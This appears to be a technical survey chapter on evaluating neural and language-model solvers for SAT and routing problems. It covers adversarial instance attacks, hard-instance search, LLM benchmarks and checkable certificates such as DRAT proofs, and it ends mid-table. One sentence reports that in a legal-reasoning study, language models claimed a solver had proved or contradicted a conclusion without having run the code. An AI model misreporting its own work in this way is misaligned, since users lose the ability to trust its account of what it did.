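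Take the formula from the beginning:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

Setting a to true leaves c ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), and setting a to false leaves b ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c). Suppose a solver outputs "satisfiable" for the original formula and "unsatisfiable" for the two shorter ones. The last two answers are errors, because b = false and c = true satisfies the first shorter formula, and b = true and c = false satisfies the second.

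Now add the clauses (¬a ∨ b) and (a ∨ c), which make the formula unsatisfiable, and suppose that the solver gives the same three answers. Both shorter formulas now reduce to b ∧ c ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), so "unsatisfiable" is correct for them and the error is the answer "satisfiable" for the whole formula. A tester who can't solve any of these formulas sees the same contradiction in both examples. (The reverse pattern is also contradictory. If a solver calls a formula unsatisfiable but calls one of the shorter formulas satisfiable, one of those answers is wrong.)

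When a solver wrongly labels a formula satisfiable, a tester can always find a contradiction by fixing the variables one at a time. At each step, the tester tries both values of a variable and continues with a formula that the solver labels satisfiable. Either the solver labels both formulas unsatisfiable at some step, or the tester reaches a complete assignment that doesn't satisfy the original formula. With 100 variables, this takes at most 200 further queries.

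A wrong "unsatisfiable" can be much harder to expose. If a program outputs "unsatisfiable" for every formula, its answers stay consistent until the tester fixes all the variables to values that satisfy the formula, which requires finding a solution first. It is easier to catch such errors by building formulas around a known satisfying assignment.

The check also gives a lower bound on the number of errors. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 unlabelled formulas from a solver's users, fixes one variable in each, and finds contradictions in 60 of the 1,000 triples. At least 60 of the 3,000 answers, or 2%, are wrong. Some of the errors may be on the shorter formulas, which can look unlike anything in the training data, so the solver might still be accurate on the originals. The error rate could also be high even if the tester finds no contradictions.

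### Changing a formula without changing its answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic attack on neural solvers in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They start from an instance with a known answer and change it slightly, choosing the changes that most increase the network's error. Attacks on image classifiers work in a similar way, but they assume that a slightly altered image keeps its label. For SAT and route planning, Geisler and colleagues allow only changes for which they can prove the new answer without running a solver.

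They use three kinds of changes for SAT:

- In a satisfiable formula with a known satisfying assignment, they add or remove literals (variables or their negations), as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true under the assignment.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, they remove literals without emptying any clause. This leaves fewer ways to satisfy each clause, so the formula stays unsatisfiable.
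- In an unsatisfiable formula, they add whole new clauses. The old clauses still can't all be true together.

For example, a = true, b = false and c = true satisfies the three-clause formula above. We can delete b from the first clause and add it to the second, which gives a ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), and the same assignment still satisfies the formula.

There are too many combinations of changes to try them all, so Geisler and colleagues let each literal be partly present in a clause, with a weight between 0 and 1. For up to 500 steps, they compute how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, and adjust the weights to increase the error. They then draw 20 actual formulas, using the weights as probabilities, and keep the one with the largest error. This method requires access to the network's parameters.

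NeuroSAT was trained on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables, half of them satisfiable. It correctly classified 89.1% of new formulas from the same generator. The attack changed at most 5% of the literals and reduced its accuracy on satisfiable formulas to below 20%. One step of adjustment alone reduced it to 26%. Even changing 0.2% of the literals, or two in a formula with 1,000, made NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas.

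Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy over satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas together only slightly, from 89.1% to 86.4%, while the attack lowered it to 50.0%. So it matters which literals change, and a tester who had tried only random changes would have concluded that NeuroSAT was robust.

Geisler and colleagues' claim that they can fool NeuroSAT on the "overwhelming majority" of instances is true only of satisfiable formulas. Removing literals fooled it on about 30% of unsatisfiable ones, and across both kinds, it still classified 50.0% of the attacked formulas correctly. But a program that always outputs "unsatisfiable" would also score 50%, and no attack could lower its score.

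The difference between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas fits a hypothesis of Selsam and colleagues that NeuroSAT outputs "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution. If so, an attack on a satisfiable formula only has to disrupt the search, while an attack on an unsatisfiable one would have to make NeuroSAT find a solution that doesn't exist. The number of message-passing rounds also fits this hypothesis. NeuroSAT typically settles on the right answer after about 15 rounds on ordinary satisfiable formulas, but on attacked ones it almost never reaches the right answer, and takes longer when it does.

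Geisler and colleagues suspect that NeuroSAT learned an easier subproblem or relied on superficial features, as Yehuda and colleagues had warned, but they also think the network may not be expressive enough. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that NeuroSAT isn't correct on all formulas of these sizes, but the network's 89.1% accuracy had already shown that. More usefully, it shows that most of the satisfiable formulas NeuroSAT gets right are very close to ones it gets wrong.

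### Adding cities to a map

In route planning, adding a city changes the shortest route, so Geisler and colleagues need a case where they can work out the new one. Suppose we know the shortest route through a set of cities, and P and Q are neighbours on it. Inserting a new city Z between them adds a detour of

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

where d is the distance between two cities. If this is smaller than the detour for every other pair of cities, then the old route with Z inserted between P and Q is the new shortest route. The reason is that removing Z from any route through all the cities leaves a route through the old ones, which can't be shorter than the old optimum. Every route with Z is therefore at least as long as the old optimum plus the smallest detour.

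For example, if four cities lie at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, the shortest route is 40 km long. We then add a city 1 km above the middle of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.2 km. The next smallest detour, between opposite corners, adds about 1.3 km. The new shortest route is therefore about 40.2 km long.

One network decides whether a route within a given length exists. When such a route did exist, adding five cities made the network answer wrongly in most cases. The task was already difficult, since the given length was only 2% above or below the optimum. A second network, which outputs a route, was more robust. After the attack, its routes on maps of 20 cities were just over 2% longer than the optimum, while those from a simple insertion method are 2.3% longer on ordinary maps. Adding five cities to a map of 20 is also a much larger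 change than modifying 5% of the literals in a formula.

### Training on the failures

If an attack finds instances that the training data lacked, adding them should help. In many learning tasks, training against attacks lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. Geisler and colleagues show that this trade-off isn't inherent to combinatorial problems, because every attacked instance has a definite right answer and a perfect solver would get all of them right. Their result doesn't establish whether a real network can learn to do so.

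They trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes through the data, with 5% of the formulas attacked. For satisfiable formulas they limited the changes to 1% of the literals, because stronger attacks made the network worse. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test formulas | Standard training | With attacked formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 54.0 |
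| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| UNI3SAT (public benchmark) | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| SATLIB (public benchmark) | 66.1 | 63.7 |

A network trained on 10% more ordinary formulas barely improved, so the attacked formulas were more useful than extra data. The gains on larger formulas are also encouraging, because the attacked formulas used in training were all small. The drop on SATLIB is within the variation between training runs. But accuracy under attack rose by only four or five points, and a network that gets 54% of attacked formulas right is still far from reliable.

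*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews several later methods for training and attacking such solvers. Zhang and colleagues estimate how hard each instance is for the current network and generate harder ones as training goes on. Zhou and colleagues defend against attacks by training a group of networks together to do well on both ordinary and hard instances.

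Lu and colleagues attack solvers by changing the links of a graph in ways that can't make the best solution worse. This gives optimisation problems a check much like the one for contradictory answers. Suppose a route planner finds a 100 km route, then returns a 104 km route after we shorten one road. The old route is still available and is now at most 100 km long, so we can tell that the new route isn't optimal without having to compute the shortest one.

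### Searching for slow instances

An attack that follows the network's error needs a solver whose output changes smoothly with its input. The method in *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) only requires running the solver. It represents an instance as a list of numbers. A general-purpose optimiser proposes a list, the solver runs on the resulting instance, and the optimiser uses the running time to choose its next list. The paper attacks exact solvers, which prove that their answers are right, so the failures it looks for are long running times.

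Their SAT instances have 200 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals each, so each instance is a list of 3,000 numbers. They ran three solvers on each formula and counted only the fastest time, so a formula had to be slow for all three. A typical random formula of this kind took 0.01 seconds. With the same number of tries, the slowest formula from random sampling took 0.47 seconds, and the slowest from the guided search took 12.0 seconds, 26 times as long. The formula from the guided search also took 13 times as long as a random formula they measured at the satisfiability threshold.

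The effect was largest for flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. The slowest of 100,000 random instances with ten jobs and five machines took a leading commercial solver 4.5 seconds. The guided search, with only 50,000 tries per run, found one that took 238.6 seconds. For Hamiltonian cycles, the guided search did only two to three times better than random sampling.

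Many of these instances are hard for one solver and easy for others. A fourth solver, which works on a different principle, solved the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. One solver took 18.2 seconds on a small scheduling instance that another solved in 0.33 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues searched for formulas that were slow for four solvers at once, including the one that had solved the 12-second formula quickly, the hardest they found took 1.36 seconds.

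They didn't attack any neural solver, so their figures don't apply to one, but much of their method does. Running time is a poor target for most networks, which do about the same amount of computation on every instance of a given size. The optimiser could instead maximise how much longer a network's route is than that of a good conventional program. For a network like NeuroSAT, the optimiser could use the average vote behind the answer, which shows how close the network is to changing it, whereas knowing only whether the answer is right or wrong does not.

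Such a search also needs labels, which may not take long to compute. At 0.01 seconds each, an exact solver can label 100,000 formulas of this size in about 17 minutes, and the search does not favour formulas that are slow for the exact solver. When a network guides a conventional program, as in the work of Khalil and colleagues, the search can sensibly target running time directly.

Two of their precautions apply to neural solvers as well. The first is to measure every discovered failure again with fresh random seeds. A solver that makes random choices may be slow on an instance only because those choices were unlucky, and a search will find such cases. One map of 20 cities took 9.97 seconds with the seeds used in the search but 1.31 seconds with new ones. The second is to give random sampling the same number of tries as the guided search, which shows how much the guidance contributed.

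Fravel and colleagues propose that every experimental paper report the worst instances that such a search finds for its own solver. They estimate that the search would take a few hundred to a few thousand processor hours per problem. The request seems reasonable for neural solvers too, given how little effort it took to find instances on which NeuroSAT fails.

### When a search finds no failures

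The conclusion we can draw from an unsuccessful search depends on how the search chose its instances. If it sampled them at random, the rule of three applies. From the 100,000 random scheduling instances, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 100,000 such instances take longer than 4.5 seconds. This bound does not rule out an instance that takes 238.6 seconds.

A guided search doesn't produce a random sample, so its failure to find anything gives no bound on the error rate. Fravel and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how badly a solver can behave, for the chosen description of instances and number of tries. A search can miss worse cases even when it uses a lot of computation. Their slowest 20-city map took 12.9 seconds with fresh seeds, while a hand-made collection contains a map of the same size that takes 28.7 seconds. When a search achieves little,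 as with Hamiltonian cycles, they can't tell whether the instances were too small, the description unsuitable or the search too short.

An unsuccessful search is evidence that a network has no failures if we know how often the search finds failures that exist. A tester can measure this on other networks that have known failures. Suppose the search finds a failure in 19 out of 20 of them, and the tester is 90% sure beforehand that a new network also fails on some instance. If the search finds nothing in the new network, that probability falls to about 31%. This assumes that the new network's failures, if it has any, are as easy to find as those of the other 20.

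The assumption no longer holds if the developers trained the network against the same search, because the remaining failures are mostly ones that this search tends to miss. The tester then needs a different search, preferably one that the developers haven't seen. An unsuccessful search gives almost no support to a claim that a network solves SAT at every size, because the circuit argument already implies that failure is nearly certain, and the failures may all be at sizes that nobody tried.

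## Language models on NP-hard problems

Unlike the neural solvers discussed so far, which accept one kind of instance in a fixed format, a general language model accepts any problem someone can describe in words, so its test score means something different.

People outside the company that trained the model usually don't know its training data. A tester can still draw fresh random formulas that the model has almost certainly never seen, and the binomial bound still applies to them. But the training text surely includes textbooks, puzzle collections and solver code, so the model may recognise a famous problem from its wording. The model can also generate thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, so the score depends on the output limit as well as the model. If the model can run programs, it may leave the search to a conventional solver, in which case the test mostly measures how well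 the model described the problem to that solver.

### What intermediate steps can add

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can decide only problems in TC⁰. Citing earlier work, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a standard conjecture holds, this excludes even 2-SAT, the easy special case of SAT with two literals per clause.

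A chain of thought removes this limit because the model can use its own output as memory. In the proofs that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, the generated tokens record the state and tape of a Turing machine, one step after another. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the known relation between tokens and computing time:

TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²)

where CoT(r(n)) contains the problems that some transformer decides with on the order of r(n) intermediate tokens on inputs of length n, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. A chain of r(n) tokens is therefore worth at least r(n) machine steps and at most about r(n)² + n².

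Many theorists conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least c^N steps on some formulas with N variables, for some constant c above 1. If so, a model that is always right needs roughly c^(N/2) tokens or more on some of them. A model with a fixed output limit would then fail on some formulas once N is large enough, however well it does on small ones.

Transformers can, in principle, solve small instances of 3-SAT. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) cites a construction by Leyan Pan and colleagues of a transformer that decides 3-SAT by backtracking in its chain of thought. But long inputs can require long chains of thought even for easy problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that an idealised model that can pass only limited information between positions needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the input length to decide whether two points of a graph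 are connected.

### Random formulas and matched pairs

Hazra and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and four models without R1's long reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They drew about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables, at clause-to-variable ratios on both sides of the satisfiability threshold. In one version, each clause listed a diner's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose a menu that satisfied at least one preference of every diner.

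The four models other than R1 did well far from the threshold when they had to find an assignment, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. R1 did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. The others also did better on formulas with many solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. R1's output contained recognisable branching and backtracking.

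This is good evidence that R1 used some kind of search. But ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, so a model could in principle try them all, and the results can't show how R1's accuracy would change with the number of variables.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. They first drew 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios of clauses to variables, from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where almost all formulas are satisfiable, and fell towards zero from 5.0 upwards. The main exceptions were GPT-5 and o1, an earlier reasoning model.

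To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues took 70 unsatisfiable formulas at each size and paired each one with a satisfiable version made by a small edit, such as negating one literal or deleting one clause. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. A program that always outputs "satisfiable" scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%.

With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right (95% confidence interval about 68% to 87%). Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%, worse than guessing, because they favoured one answer. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished in time. A pair can be right only if both runs finish, so the 35% must exclude pairs with unfinished runs. If we count those pairs as failures, GPT-5 got at most about 7% right.

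Zhang and colleagues also tested formulas with two items per clause. GPT-5 kept a high pair score up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost entirely beyond ten variables. NP-hardness can't explain that failure, since a fast algorithm can solve these formulas.

Another test used the same 3-SAT formulas translated into vertex cover problems, which ask whether some k points in a graph touch every link. The translation keeps the answers the same, but GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%, roughly the level of guessing. A general procedure for one version would also solve the other after translation. But the usual translation turns 25 variables and 94 clauses into a graph with 332 points and 589 links, so the drop may come from the longer input.

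Requiring an assignment with every "satisfiable" answer is a stricter way to handle models' preference for that answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this and reports that Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3% of unsatisfiable instances satisfiable.

Language models' scores on NP-hard problems become outdated quickly. *ZebraLogic* (2025) groups logic-grid puzzles by the number of possible solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but only 1.0% of those in the group with the most possible solutions. That was the best result at the time for a model without extended reasoning, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) addresses this with generators that can produce instances of NP-complete problems at any size. Testers can keep raising the size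 until a new model fails, and a program can still check the solutions quickly.

### The same problem in other words

*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) compares NP-hard optimisation problems in textbook wording with the same problems told as everyday stories. All models without extended reasoning did much worse on the stories. Reasoning models had mixed results and sometimes did better on the stories. DeepSeek R1 solved the stories by recognising the textbook problem and using a strategy for it. This method is sensible, but many real planning tasks don't correspond to a single textbook problem.

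Verma made an even smaller change, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses of five pigeonhole formulas to make 15 copies of each. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five originals unsatisfiable but was right on only 6.7% of the copies, so its perfect score had depended on how the formulas were written. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, was right on none of the originals and 6.7% of the copies.

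In his main experiment, Verma tested whether formulas that are hard for conventional solvers are also hard for language models. He built two families of unsatisfiable formulas from graphs, with nearly the same clause-to-variable ratio. At about 60 variables, a conventional solver reaches 51 times as many dead ends on one family as on the other. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the family that is easier for the solver, but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower on it.

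How hard the formulas were for the solver didn't predict the models' errors. But the models saw only formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and at 24 variables the number of dead ends the solver hit differed between the two families by a factor of only about 3.5. Since every formula in both families is unsatisfiable, accuracy measures only how often a model outputs "unsatisfiable", whether or not it has found a contradiction.

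### Output limits, slips and missing procedures

A model may fail on a large instance because it reaches its output limit, makes an error in a long computation, or has no procedure for the problem. Researchers have argued about these causes since 2025, mostly using puzzles that aren't NP-hard.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule gives every move, so the puzzle requires no search, but n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed almost completely at around eight disks. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

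Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens, which is clearly right for very large puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. Critics also pointed out that some of the largest River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, have no solution.

Neither point explains the failures on smaller puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, or about 118 per move at eight disks, and concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint. Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also found, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts, that models used fewer tokens on puzzles that were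 too large for them. A run that stops early hasn't hit its token limit, although a model may shorten its answer because the full list of moves would be too long.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to errors in execution. To test this, they gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right completes 127 moves without an error 88% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. They also found that models make more errors once their earlier output contains errors, and that reasoning before each answer reduces this effect.

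*BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly up to move 22, then made an illegal move. Its output described the puzzle as finished after 63 moves instead of the necessary 127.

Slips convincingly explain failures on long Tower of Hanoi solutions, but not on River Crossing puzzles that take 11 moves. To fail nine times out of ten on those, a model would have to get almost one move in five wrong. An error rate that high suggests that the model lacks a procedure for solving the puzzle, or at least can't keep track of its rules.

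Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help them, which fits either view. Critics suggested that it didn't help because the models already knew the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no benefit. But a model that makes slips would fail even with the right algorithm.

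Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on rearranging stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible. The model produced optimal plans for problems far larger than those on which LAMA, a conventional planner, failed. Beyond some size, it switched abruptly from perfect plans to complete failures. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, but the model used about 47 tokens per step regardless of plan length, which suggests that it constructed these plans directly, with little search.

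On SAT, the final answer is short, so a length limit restricts only the reasoning. Verma gave Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, 16,384 tokens for each formula. On random unsatisfiable formulas with about six clauses per variable, all 28 runs that gave an answer had reached the cap, and only one of those answers was correct. These formulas are easier for a conventional solver than any other unsatisfiable family in the test. The model may have lacked an efficient procedure, or it may have used too many words to carry one out. Distinguishing these explanations would require runs with a higher cap.

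The model provider hadn't flagged any of these runs as cut off, but Verma found them by counting tokens. Formatting can also hide the cause of a failure. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the reasoning model o3 made over three times as many syntax errors as logic errors, whereas Gemini 3.1 made only three syntax errors in 300 proofs.

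### Writing the program

A model that writes a program doesn't have to carry out thousands of steps in text. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tests whether twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, can write Python programs that solve 2,114 problem statements. It pairs each NP-complete problem with one that has a polynomial-time algorithm and differs in a single detail, such as colouring a graph with two colours instead of three. Another model rewrote the textbook statements as everyday scenarios, for up to ten rounds, until four other models' programs failed. A program passes only if it solves every test case.

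GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 68.4% of the NP-complete statements and 94.4% of the polynomial-time ones. The twelve models averaged 35.4% and 63.8%, respectively. These figures don't estimate how the models would do on ordinary statements, because the rewriting was designed to find failures. It lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on the NP-complete problems and 29.6 on the polynomial-time ones, so part of the original gap between the two groups came from familiar wording.

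Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the average score of programs for the NP-complete problems only slightly, from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most failing programs were wrong or didn't run, and that few were just too slow. The scores at the two time limits are weak evidence for this, because a program that takes 2ᴺ steps can handle only about three more variables when given ten times as long. Their count of failed test cases is better evidence. On NP-complete problems, 44.1% of the failures were crashes, 33.2% were wrong answers and 22.7% were timeouts. Across both kinds of problem, nearly half of the crashes came from malformed code, such as programs cut off before the end.

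A high score on one problem doesn't show much about search either. Gemma-3-27B, a small open model, passed on only 25.0% of NP-complete statements but had the highest score on 3-SAT, with 78.7% compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple backtracking was probably enough to solve those test formulas.

### Handing the search to a solver

The program can also pass the problem to a conventional solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared this with writing the whole search in Python, using 100 problems with 4,577 instances and a limit of 256 seconds per instance. In two of the three conditions, the model described the variables and constraints to the solver CP-SAT, either through Python or in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The table shows the percentage of instances solved correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of returned answers that were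 correct.

| Model | Own search in Python | CP-SAT through Python | CP-SAT through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4 (81.2) | 70.2 (89.3) | 52.2 (92.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 (85.6) | 71.6 (87.8) | 54.4 (92.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1 (60.9) | 43.9 (83.9) | 30.0 (88.8) |

Both CP-SAT conditions use the same solver, so the difference between them comes from the language models, which seem to write Python more fluently than MiniZinc.

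Any solution CP-SAT returns satisfies the constraints in its input, so a wrong answer points to an error in translating the problem into that input. Wang and colleagues checked 750 solutions from CP-SAT, called through Python, that broke the rules of the original problem, and traced every one to a mistranslation. In 38% of these cases, the model had dropped a constraint from a long description. In 16%, it had assumed a more familiar problem, for example by requiring a route through every market when the buyer could skip some. In 10%, it had misread special values in the data. The remaining 36% came from ambiguous output formats, which are arguably a flaw in the benchmark.

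Most failures, however, were missing answers. With CP-SAT through Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid output on 18.4% of instances, nearly always because of timeouts, and a wrong answer on 10.0%. The timeouts could come from hard instances or from clumsy translations that slowed the search. Asking the models for faster programs typically gave a speed-up of only 3% to 12%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score with CP-SAT through Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, in part because it added limits on the variables without proving they were valid.

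A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct translation. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a model can reach the exact optimum while stating only half of the required constraints, if the missing ones don't affect that instance. For example, a translation that omits the capacity of delivery vans gives the right routes on days when everything fits. In one evaluation cited in the survey, the solver found a solution for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's translations, but only 0.5% of the translations were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Test instances should therefore include cases where each constraint changes the answer. A person can also read the translation, which is much harder with a network's weights.

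The tester also has to check that the solver ran. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning, language models sometimes reported that a solver had proved or contradicted a conclusion when they had never run the code. When the researchers ran it, the solver did neither.

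## Checking each answer instead of the solver

A user who can check each answer doesn't need to know how often the solver errs. If the checking program is correct, every answer it accepts is correct, regardless of the solver or the distribution the instance came from. The solver's quality then affects only how many answers pass the check. Some kinds of answers are harder to check than others.

### Satisfying assignments

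To check an assignment, a program goes through the clauses once and looks for a true literal in each. If a and c are true and b is false, it finds a, c and ¬b in the three clauses of (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), so it accepts the assignment. Checking a million three-literal clauses takes at most three million look-ups, which a program can do in a fraction of a second.

This makes even an unreliable network usable. Suppose a network finds a satisfying assignment for 15% of a user's formulas, which is about NeuroSAT's rate on the larger solvable 4-SAT formulas. The user can run the network first, check its output and pass the other 85% to an exact solver. If the network takes t seconds per formula and the exact solver takes T, the average time changes from T to t + 0.85·T, so the network is worth running if t is less than 15% of T. (This assumes that the formulas the network solves are as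 slow for the exact solver as the others. They are probably easier, which would reduce the saving.)

If the network finds no assignment, the user learns almost nothing, because the formula may still have one.

### Proofs of unsatisfiability

Conventional SAT solvers can support the answer "unsatisfiable" with a proof file. The standard format is DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology). A DRAT proof lists the clauses that the solver adds to the formula or deletes from it, and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. To check an added clause, the checker usually sets all of its literals to false and follows the values this forces until every literal in some other clause is false.

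Take the unsatisfiable five-clause formula from the beginning:

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c)

A proof needs only two lines:

1. The clause b. If b were false, (a ∨ b) would force a to be true, and (¬a ∨ b) would have no true literal. So b must be true.
2. The empty clause. Since b is true, (¬b ∨ ¬c) forces c to be false. Then (¬a ∨ c) forces a to be false, and (a ∨ c) has no true literal.

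The checker never guesses a value, so it runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the formula and the proof. Such checkers can be small programs, and researchers have proved some correct with proof assistants. The SAT Competition, the main contest for these solvers, began requiring proofs in the 2010s.

The proofs can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers with two colours, and the proof was about 200 terabytes.

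For some families of formulas, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long. Resolution is the rule that combines (x ∨ A) and (¬x ∨ B) into (A ∨ B). Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that resolution proofs also grow exponentially for almost all large random 3-SAT formulas with a fixed clause-to-variable ratio above the threshold. The proofs that conventional solvers write usually correspond to resolution proofs of similar length, so they usually grow exponentially on these formulas too.

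DRAT is more powerful than resolution because it also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as a simple test shows that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A proof can therefore introduce new variables as abbreviations, such as a variable x that is true exactly when a and b are both true. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that abbreviations give short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas. Nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs exponentially long DRAT proofs, but if NP ≠ coNP, some family of unsatisfiable formulas has no DRAT proofs of polynomial length. Solvers rarely find useful abbreviations on their own.

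NeuroSAT does not produce such a proof. The user has to run an exact solver to get one, so the network's answer saves no time even when it is right.

### Lower bounds for routes

A program can easily check that a route visits every city once and then add up the distances. To show that no route is shorter, we also need a lower bound, a length that no route can go below.

Michael Jünger and William Pulleyblank described a way to draw such bounds on a map. We place a disc around each city so that no two discs overlap. Every route has to reach the centre of each disc and leave again, which takes at least twice the radius, so the route is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii. If four cities lie at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, discs with a radius of 5 km give a bound of 2 × 20 = 40 km. The route around the square is 40 km long, so it is the shortest.

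Discs give a weak bound when the cities form clusters. Suppose six cities form two triangles with 1 km sides, placed so that two corners of one triangle face two corners of the other across a gap of 100 km. Discs with a radius of 0.5 km give a bound of only 6 km. But every route must also cross the gap at least twice. A ring 99 km wide fits around one triangle and its discs without overlapping the discs of the other. Crossing this ring twice adds 198 km, so the bound rises to 204 km. A route that uses both 100 km crossings and two sides of each triangle matches this bound, so no route is shorter.

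To check the bound, a program confirms for each pair of cities that their discs and the rings between them fit within the distance between the two cities. The check doesn't depend on how someone found the discs and rings, so a network could propose them.

For many maps, even the best bound of this kind is shorter than the shortest route, typically by a little under 1% if the cities are scattered at random. But if the bound is 200 km and a network outputs a route of 206 km, the user still knows, without knowing the optimum, that this route is at most 3% longer than the shortest one. An average gap on test maps gives no such guarantee for any single map.

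Exact solvers close the remaining gap by adding further constraints and splitting the problem into cases, each with its own bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was optimal, using more than a century of processor time. They later published data that let a separate program check the proof.

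### Hybrids that keep an exact solver in charge

A network can also help an exact solver search. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver branches by setting an unassigned variable to true or false, derives the values this forces, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks. This clause follows from the formula whichever branches the solver chose, so a network can choose them without making a "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" answer wrong. The solver can still write a DRAT proof, and checking it protects the user from programming errors in the modified solver.

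In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose branches for the solver CaDiCaL. To produce training data, they stopped the solver partway through a search, tried several branches from the same point and let the solver continue from each. If only one of two branches led to an answer within the budget, they preferred that one. If both did, they compared how much work each took and how directly it led to the answer. They left out pairs for which these criteria conflicted. The network learned to give preferred branches higher scores.

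They then tested the network on 2,000 new formulas from each of three generators, with a separate training set for each. The solver could call the network up to five times per formula. The number of contradictions the solver ran into, a common measure of search effort, fell by 42%, 21% and 44%.

The gains were much smaller on the SAT Competition's formulas, 400 from each year:

| Year | Solved by CaDiCaL | Solved with the network | Change in penalised average time |
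|---|---|---|---|
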